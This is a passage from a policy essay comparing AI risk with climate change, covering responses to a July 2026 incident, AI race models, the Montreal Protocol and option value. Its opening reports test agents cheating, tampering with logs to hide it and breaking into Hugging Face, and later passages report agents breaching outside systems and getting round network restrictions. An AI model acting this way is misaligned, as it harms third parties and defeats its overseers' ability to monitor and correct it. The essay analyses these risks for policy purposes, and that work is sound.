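An incident in July 2026 might have made the larger danger visible. OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking skills, using agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later described the test to a Senate subcommittee, and Liu (2026) reports his figures in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test, and they spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs.

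The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published detailed reports on 26 August. The table lists the main political responses up to early December.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Does it bind AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two House members, one from each party, introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | No, it was still in committee in late November |
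| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | It creates no new safety duty |
| 29 September | Trump and the heads of six technology companies sign an accord on safety audits | No, it is voluntary |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue" AI | No, and OpenAI's chief executive declined to attend |
| November | House members of both parties form a caucus on AI safety, which plans to respond quickly to incidents | No |
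| November and December | Members of Congress present three stronger bills on frontier AI | No, none had passed |
| By 4 December | A White House task force tells frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December | Unclear, since the accord on audits is voluntary |

None of these had clearly created a new legal duty by early December. Developers may still be under more pressure than the law alone imposes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring government approval before a model's release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

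The intrusion does not explain everything in the table either. One of the three stronger bills, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a June draft. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress two months after the intrusion, with Trump still opposed to regulation.

A court could act before Congress does. On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It wants an injunction barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit". If the group wins, the first binding consequence of the intrusion will come from an existing law.

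Five months is a short time for a legislature to act. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, Congress took more than a year to pass its law reorganising the federal disaster agency. It matters more whether interest in AI incidents will last until the new Congress can pass a law.

### How long the attention lasts

Extreme weather changes votes on climate policy, but not everywhere. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger found that support for Californian ballot measures on climate rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within five kilometres of a recent wildfire. The effect almost disappeared beyond 15 kilometres, and it was also close to zero in strongly Republican areas, where fewer people connect wildfires with climate change. David Konisky and colleagues found that recent extreme weather made Americans modestly more concerned about climate change, but that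 older events had no effect.

Healy and Malhotra describe a similar pattern after Katrina. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The surveys asked slightly different questions, so the fall was probably less steep than it looks. Something similar had happened after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The government began to improve the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978, but it later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Katrina struck.

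Public concern can have lasting results if people commit money while concern is high. Experts had called California's Central Valley levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, seven months before Katrina. In 2006, 64 per cent of California voters approved $4.1 billion in flood-control bonds. Support was 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, which would receive little of the benefit. Voters had watched Katrina strike another state, and they had a specific measure to approve.

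The bills before Congress now give AI policy some specific measures too. It may also have an advantage over climate policy, because opinion does not yet divide so sharply by party. In the August survey, 52 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats opposed local data centres. But almost nobody experienced the Hugging Face intrusion the way people experience a wildfire near their home. The victims were companies, and most people could learn of it only from the news.

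Warnings about AI may also become harder to see as the danger grows. Climate damage, by contrast, becomes more obvious as the planet warms, and scientists can measure temperatures without relying on oil companies. Incidents inside AI companies often become public only if the companies disclose them, and Senator Andy Kim worried at the September hearing that many never become public.

Even METR's inquiry into the July attack had gaps. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that some of the agents' activity went unrecorded and that the investigators used other AI agents to help examine the logs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told the senators that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in ways people could not fully understand. If an agent hid its cheating better than these did, newspapers would have less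 to report.

Tests can make some dangers visible without an accident. In November, the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, reported that its testers had obtained material for viable terrorist attack plans from four popular chatbots within 12 hours. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the test, responded by calling for legislation. OpenAI replied that the testers had used an older version of ChatGPT and that its safeguards had improved since. Developers can say this about any test of a fast-changing product, and sometimes they will be right.

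### False reassurance and the wrong rules

Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "warning shots", but people may conclude from them that the danger is manageable. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the attackers stole no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. In November, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "close to zero". He has a commercial interest in open AI models, and Exame notes that the figure is his personal judgement. Still, the public could reasonably notice that hundreds of agents escaped their test and life went on as before.

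That inference is weak for decisive risk, because the damage from one incident depends on the agents' capabilities and goals, and later agents may differ in both. The July attack is better evidence of whether developers can keep agents inside a test than of how much harm an escape could cause. For accumulative risk, repeated small incidents are part of the harm, and people who get used to them may stop objecting.

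Incidents can also lead governments to fix the wrong thing. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help the victims. This was partly why the agency put more emphasis on relief and less on preparedness. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to a large increase in preparedness spending, but mostly for terrorism. Other federal spending on natural disaster preparedness fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election.

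Some of the proposals that followed the Hugging Face intrusion have the same weakness. Hawley wants AI developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Liability could make them more careful, but only about losses that they could afford to cover and that a court would still exist to assess. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said at a *Newsweek* event after the election that liability law would be inadequate for existential risk. Rules on electricity prices may be good policy for the people who pay the bills, but they are even less relevant to that risk, because a developer could comply with all of them and still lose control of a model.

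The AI Kill Switch Act addresses the problem more directly, since it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not apply to the incident that prompted it. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law.

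## How many actors must cooperate, and what they gain by not cooperating

Suppose that cutting emissions by one unit costs a country $1 and brings the whole world $5 in benefits. A country that receives 2 per cent of those benefits gains only $0.10, so it loses by acting. It free-rides instead, and still gains $0.10 from each unit that others cut. A country that receives 30 per cent gains $1.50, so it does better by acting, whatever the others do. In this example, only countries with more than a fifth of the benefits have a reason of their own to act, and even they do too little if each further unit costs more than the last. The country with 30 per cent stops when the next unit would cost more than $1.50, although the world as a whole would gain from further cuts until a unit costs $5.

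Nearly 200 governments share the benefits of a stable climate, and most of the shares are tiny. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) writes that in such a Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome that is best for everyone may be out of reach without a central authority to enforce it.

### Who would have to hold back

A few large emitters produce much of the world's greenhouse gases. According to the European Commission's EDGAR database, China produced about 29 per cent in 2024, the United States 11 per cent, India 8 per cent and the European Union 6 per cent. But the rest of the world produced almost half, and all these totals come from millions of firms and households.

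Advanced AI is much more concentrated. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it knew of, and China 15 per cent. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the total. Epoch's list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain, but two governments clearly have authority over most of the leading companies. Even fewer firms make the most advanced chips.

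The number of companies that must hold back depends on how capable a model has to be before it is dangerous. In September 2026, two Anthropic models had the highest scores, 58 and 56, on a model capability index kept by the firm Artificial Analysis. The electronics maker Xiaomi said its best model scored about 46, just ahead of two other Chinese models. All three are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. If only the very best models are dangerous, an agreement among three or four companies might be enough. If models at Xiaomi's level are dangerous too, an agreement would need perhaps a dozen companies, and it would come too late to cover the models already released.

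The benefits of restraint may also be large enough to justify one country acting alone. Jones's case for a large safety budget rests on the value Americans place on their own lives, so a government that accepted this argument would not need other countries to share the cost. But its restraint might still achieve nothing if another country went ahead.

### Adding up efforts, or depending on the worst

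In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) sorts global public goods by whose effort determines the result. Cutting emissions depends on the aggregate effort of all states. Other goods depend on the weakest link, the state that contributes least. Smallpox eradication is the standard example, because as long as the disease survived in one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating. A third kind needs only a single best effort, such as one successful mission to deflect an asteroid. Barrett treats mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do, as a separate problem.

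Limiting AI risk involves several kinds of collective problem. Safety research is close to a single-best-effort problem, because once one laboratory had found and published a reliable method of controlling advanced systems, everyone could use it. Keeping a dangerous system contained is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a single careless developer could cause a disaster for all. Accumulative risk depends on everyone's combined effort, as climate change does.

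A small group of countries can make some progress on climate change by itself. If countries with half the world's emissions cut theirs by half, the total falls by a quarter, minus any emissions that move abroad with polluting industry. In a weakest-link problem, the result depends on how those outside the group react. If five AI developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 per cent. If four of them cut their own risk to 0.1 per cent and the fifth stays at 2 per cent, the total risk falls to 2.4 per cent, so partial cooperation helps a lot. But if the fifth takes advantage of their caution to rush ahead, and its risk rises to 10 per cent, the total is 10.4 per cent, slightly higher than before the other four cut theirs.

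A country that free-rides on climate policy mostly just fails to help. In AI, an actor that refuses to cooperate may become more dangerous because others hold back, so having few developers to coordinate is less of an advantage than it seems.

### Why a racer takes risks

Race dynamics are the pressure on each actor to move faster and take more risk because a rival might get there first. The best-known model of them comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

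A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

When a team trims its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the amount trimmed divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The extra danger affects its own calculation only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n equal teams. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

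s = μ / (en)

as long as this is below 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Each of five teams counts the danger it adds at only a fifth of its size, much as a country with a fifth of the benefits undervalues its emissions cuts.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | Chance if every team knows all of them |
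|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, whereas a team that doesn't know where its rivals stand has to hedge. The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or e for real companies. The model also assumes that each team chooses its level of safety only once, so none can slow down in response to another.

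As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, Armstrong's model assumes that a disaster hurts all firms equally. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a bleaker result from the same assumption. Two rivals are deciding whether to deploy AGI, and the winner takes everything. Let V be the value of a successful AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each rival and I the cost of deploying. The two payoffs are

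- going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival go first: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Going first is therefore better whenever V > I/π, however large D is.

Suppose deploying AGI costs 1, the chance of safety is 90 per cent and a catastrophe causes each rival a loss of 100. Both rivals will race if AGI is worth more than about 1.1, but deploying has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than about 12.2. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where each rival rushes to do something that it expects to leave it worse off than if nobody did it. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the upper limit rises to about 112 while the lower one stays at about 1.1, so a greater danger enlarges the suicide region without deterring anyone.

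The problem gets worse if each rival thinks it is the more careful one. If a developer puts its own chance of a safe outcome at 90 per cent and its rival's at 85 per cent, going first reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 5 units. That exceeds the cost of deploying, so the developer would go first even if AGI were otherwise worthless. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees it in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, each of whom has justified building advanced AI partly by what others would do with it.

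D cancels because Tan compares going first with letting the rival go first, and in both cases someone deploys now. If both waited, safety research would have more time, the chance of catastrophe would fall, and D would matter again. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found stable cooperation in a similar contest when the harm from misaligned AI was greater than the advantage of going first. He replies that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas he takes the rival's acceleration for granted. So his result applies to racers who are sure that their rival will not wait, and the main dispute is whether they should be so sure.

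### A problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument the usual case for a race between the United States and China. On this view, superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, winning would be worth much less than it appears:

- A nuclear-armed rival that saw the advantage coming would have reason to attack the project before it was finished.
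- A system able to defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a race would leave little time to learn how to control it.
- Even under control, it would give whoever ran it enough power to overthrow the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side prefers to race even if the other holds back. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence instead presents a "trust dilemma", in which each side wants to race only if the other does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table swaps these last two figures, but their description requires this version.) It is stable for both to hold back or for both to race, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

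With these payoffs, holding back takes surprisingly little trust. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p is above 1/9, about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint is worth only 3, the required probability rises to 50 per cent. If it is worth less than the 2 that a lone racer gets, racing is better however much the sides trust each other, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. In Tan's account, the winner gets total dominance, while in Katzke and Futerman's, the winner gets a high chance of war, loss of control or tyranny. They disagree about how much winning is worth, and no experiment can settle that in advance.

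Even states that fear the technology may race to build it if they lack assurance that their rivals will refrain. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States refrains. It considers these outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about survival will build. If inspections could reduce the chance of China building to below 10 per cent, the same government would refrain. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

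Companies may need more than assurance. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety advances at a steady speed. The risk of a disaster that ends all profits grows once the leading firm gets ahead of safety. Racing is the only equilibrium when this risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate risk, firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. A shared catastrophe deters these firms, unlike Tan's firms, because each can see the other slow down and respond.

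However, the risk has to be very high. Suppose that two firms' profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both raced, and that safety advances half as fast as the firms can, so keeping pace with safety reduces their annual profit growth by 10 percentage points. Under Fudenberg and Koh's equations, two evenly matched firms prefer pacing together to racing together only if the risk of disaster from racing is equivalent to at least 10 per cent a year. Jones's baseline risk is 1 per cent over a decade, and he finds that even this justifies a large sacrifice. The difference arises because the firms in the model count only their lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to society.

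Transparency helps here, contrary to Armstrong's result, because the firms can react to one another. If a company can hide its newest model, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. But Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when stopping is irreversible and firms doubt each other's rationality, a moderate improvement in monitoring can make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. This incentive to wait disappears only when detection is very fast.

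### What companies did in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A month later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

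In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that advocated slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation, and committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators regardless of what others did. Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

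These statements fit Katzke and Futerman's account, since the executives say they would hold back if others did. But players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would say the same, because they also prefer universal restraint to a universal race. Katzke and Futerman's account differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma in what a company would do if it were certain that its rivals had stopped. Hassabis said he would cooperate in that situation, but someone who intended to cheat would also say so.

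Actual pauses are better evidence. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during tests, halted external evaluations of hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent in a training run got round its network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the company also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

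The developers made these pauses without waiting for a rival to agree. That counts against the simplest view of a race, in which nobody ever slows down, and against Tan's prediction that smaller disasters will not deter developers. But the two August pauses lasted only weeks, and releases continued around them. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay.

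The companies also had self-interested reasons for caution. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, and its rivals do not share those costs. In Tan's own model, a cost that falls only on the company that deploys does not cancel out. No one believed that GPT-6.1 Astra would win the race outright, either, so OpenAI's decision to shelve it is weak evidence of what the company would do with a model that might.

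Governments showed less interest in holding back. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". After his summit with Xi Jinping that month, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks, but announced no limits on development.

### Winners and losers at home

All these models treat a country or a company as a single actor that worries about what others will do. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger (2020) doubt that this worry has held back climate policy. If free-riding were the main obstacle, governments would make their efforts depend on what other countries did, and would do more once a treaty dealt with free-riders. Aklin and Mildenberger find that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, with or without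 such a treaty. When Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, no other country followed.

Aklin and Mildenberger think that conflict within countries explains the record at least as well as free-riding between them. Coal companies, carmakers and their workers lose from climate policy, other industries gain, and policy changes when one side defeats the other. Robert Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, counted more than $2 billion spent on lobbying the US Congress about climate between 2000 and 2016. Industries that produced or depended on fossil fuels outspent environmental groups and the renewable energy industry by about ten to one. Aklin and Mildenberger grant that the two theories often predict the same behaviour, since a government may do nothing because it is free-riding or because its coal industry has won.

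The same ambiguity arises with AI. Companies that oppose regulation often say it would give China the lead. They may sincerely worry about the race, or they may find the argument convenient because regulation would lose them money. Rules that bind all domestic rivals equally offer a partial test. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required safety precautions from any developer of very large models that did business in the state, so no American company could have gained on another by ignoring it. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The companies may have feared Chinese competitors or disliked this particular bill, but fear of one another cannot have been their only reason.

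AI companies have since put much more money into politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Fossil-fuel companies, by contrast, seldom financed the campaign for tighter limits on their own industry. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics of pacing who suspect a commercial motive, because regulation could protect established firms from newcomers.

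Industry spending does not always decide policy. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry had wanted the ban. The industry is also divided in a way that may help regulation, since OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. If Aklin and Mildenberger's reading also holds for AI, a treaty with China is less urgent than a domestic coalition that benefits from restraint. But such a coalition would not help much against a weakest link, because a country that defeats its own AI lobby can still suffer from another country's accident.

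### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful environmental treaty dealt with chemicals that had few producers. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, about two dozen governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later strengthened this to a phase-out, and every country eventually joined.

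Large countries had little reason to free-ride on the Montreal Protocol. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Cass Sunstein (2007) compares official American estimates from the time. Complying would cost the United States about $21 billion. The benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be about $3,575 billion if other countries complied and $1,373 billion if the United States acted alone. In terms of the opening example, a unit of effort costing 1 returned about 65 to the country even if it acted alone. For the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, Sunstein cites a cost to the United States of $325 billion and a benefit of $12 billion.

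DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, also had relatively little to lose from a ban. It made about a quarter of the world's supply, but CFCs accounted for only about 2 per cent of its revenue. It had resumed research on substitutes in 1986 and could expect to sell them once CFCs were banned. Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty, and later a fund for poorer countries, helped persuade the remaining countries to join.

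AI resembles this case in its small number of producers and, if Jones is right, in how much a single large country would gain from removing the risk. It differs in that producers would have no substitute to sell after a ban. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists this among the reasons why coordination on AI is harder than past arms control. He also calculates that it is harder than climate policy by orders of magnitude, but the calculation comes from a preliminary working paper and depends on an index he designed himself. He counts low barriers to entry as another obstacle, which is hard to reconcile with the concentration of computing power at the frontier.

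The point about substitutes is partly right. Someone who wants help drafting letters can use last year's model almost as well as this year's, so a safe substitute already exists for much ordinary work. But a government that wants an advantage over a rival's hackers needs the best model. DuPont could also give up CFCs with little loss of revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic would be restricting the product that brings in almost all of theirs.

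## Irreversible harm and the case for acting before the evidence is in

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Acting early made sense because restricting CFCs unnecessarily would have been much easier to correct than restricting them too late. If scientists had been wrong, DuPont could have started making CFCs again within a few years. They were right, and the CFCs that companies had already released will stay in the atmosphere for decades.

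### The value of waiting to learn

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information is on its way, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called option value. Even a government that doesn't mind risk should take it into account.

Suppose a new technology yields 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case it causes a loss of 100 in the second period instead of yielding 10. A government that waits one period finds out whether the technology is harmful.

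| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 10 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 | −2 |
| Deploy now, and withdraw it if harmful | 10 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 18 |
| Wait, then deploy only if safe | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |

A technology that is worth deploying now if the government can withdraw it may be worth delaying if it can't. If the yield is 15, deploying irreversibly now is worth 7, which passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth 12. If the yield is 30, deploying irreversibly now is worth 34 and waiting is worth 24. Deploying now is the better choice when the yield is above 20, which is the 20 per cent chance of harm multiplied by its cost of 100.

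An official who counts only the first period gains 10 by deploying and nothing by waiting, so deploys in every case. The harm here is only one period away, but the option value of waiting still goes to whoever is in office later.

Waiting has value in this example only because the government learns in the meantime whether the technology is safe. If it learned nothing, it would face the same bad gamble in the second period and should turn it down, so waiting would be worth 0.

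### Carbon and sunk investment

Opponents of emissions cuts have often said that governments should wait for better evidence. A country that waits in this sense keeps emitting, so it belongs in the first row of the table. Much of the carbon will still be in the atmosphere when the evidence arrives, and removing it is slow and expensive.

Climate policy also requires irreversible investment, which is a reason to wait. An electricity company that replaces a coal plant with a wind farm can't get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. Whether this matters more than the irreversibility of emissions depends on what governments would do after bad news about the climate. The carbon already in the air doesn't limit their choices much if they would only want to emit less from then on, but it limits them severely if they would want to remove carbon, for example because an ice sheet had begun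 to collapse. Sunk investment can also favour early action, since the owner of a new coal plant will want to run it for decades.

Restraint on AI requires much less sunk investment than climate policy does. A developer that holds back a finished model can still release it the next year if the danger turns out not to be real.

### Small chances of extreme damage

The economist Martin Weitzman based a different argument for early action on the worst cases. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 1, and each time the loss grows tenfold, its probability falls by a factor of 100. These cases add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on to the expected loss, so the extremes hardly matter. But if the probability falls only by a factor of 5 each time, they add 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, and the expected loss has no upper limit. This is an extreme example of a fat tail.

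Weitzman thought climate damage has a fat tail, because nobody has observed how a modern climate responds to such a rapid rise in carbon dioxide. If so, unlikely and poorly understood outcomes should dominate the calculation. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the result depends on strong assumptions, including that society would give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin.

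A 2026 article in *Resources*, a magazine on environmental and energy policy, applies Weitzman's reasoning to AI. Its author doesn't know how likely a catastrophe is, but thinks even a small chance justifies guardrails, especially because the danger may be only a few years away.

However, the case for AI safety doesn't depend on a fat tail. Jones's argument for a large safety budget requires only a 1 per cent risk and a finite value for each life. Weitzman's argument is more useful against someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000.

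That person could also argue that if small chances of enormous losses deserve so much weight, so do small chances of enormous gains. Some people expect AI to cure most diseases or prevent other catastrophes. Hardly anyone expects comparable gains from burning more coal, so Weitzman's argument supports caution more clearly for climate than for AI.

### What nobody could undo

Ojanen saw lock-in as a risk in both climate change and AI. The physics is well established for carbon, but support for the possible forms of AI lock-in is much more uneven.

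| Possible lock-in | Why it might be permanent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Published model weights | Anyone can copy the files, and nobody can recall every copy | Established, though the harm that follows is uncertain |
| Economic dependence | Firms and public services lose the staff and skills to work without AI | Plausible from earlier technologies, but conjecture as a permanent condition |
| Entrenched power | A ruling group uses AI for surveillance and force, and no longer needs other people's cooperation | AI surveillance exists, but a regime that nobody can remove is conjecture |
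| A system beyond human control | It copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down | Conjecture, although agents have broken out of tests |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In 2023, Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta could not get them back. Weights resemble carbon emissions in this respect, except that a single release of weights can be enough to cause lasting harm.

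The harm from releasing an open model may be reversible even though the release is not. Software companies can fix the flaws that the model helps hackers find, and the model soon falls behind newer ones. A model that helped someone design a pathogen would be worse, because vaccines take longer to produce than software updates.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence. They point out that many of the scenarios for these outcomes depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated. Evidence that AI could cause serious disruption does not show that people would be unable to recover from it. Likewise, handing decisions to AI systems becomes permanent disempowerment only if people lose every realistic way of taking the decisions back.

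Dependence on AI is the hardest case to judge, because it would develop gradually. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman suggest in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) that schools may be unable to stop using language models even if the models turn out to harm learning. Schools could presumably go back to handwritten exams, but a company that had dismissed its programmers five years earlier would find it harder to stop using the models.

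Investment also creates some lock-in. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and they will resist rules that reduce their returns, as the owners of coal plants do. But AI chips become outdated within several years, while a coal plant can run for forty years, so the lock-in may fade sooner in AI if companies don't keep reinvesting.

### How slowly to adopt a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman apply option value to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, half the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they suffer damage worth one to five times their output. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the more confident people become that there won't be one.

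The inputs are a 20 per cent initial probability that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a discount rate of 4 per cent. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. The best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

Counterintuitively, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Second, when a technology grows almost as fast as people discount the future, most of its value lies far ahead, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead favours faster adoption.

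These long delays depend partly on the model's starting conditions. In the first year the new technology is no better than the old one, so adopting it early brings no benefit. In the slower-growing case, Acemoglu and Lensman's equations imply that no sector should switch for about 18 years. If the new technology were 20 per cent better from the beginning, the first sectors should switch after about three years, though the last should still wait about 35.

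Private companies would move faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes can correct the problem if they differ by sector, and that banning AI in only the most dangerous sectors can also help. They present the model as a first attempt and warn that its inputs are highly uncertain. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology, whose mistakes society will have time to correct, would choose inputs that give much less reason to wait.

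### When deploying teaches more than waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which only real use reveals the harm. His table shows how the chance to learn changes the best level of early adoption, compared with having no chance to learn. In the table, an optimist is someone who already expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

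| How society learns | If it can withdraw AI | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

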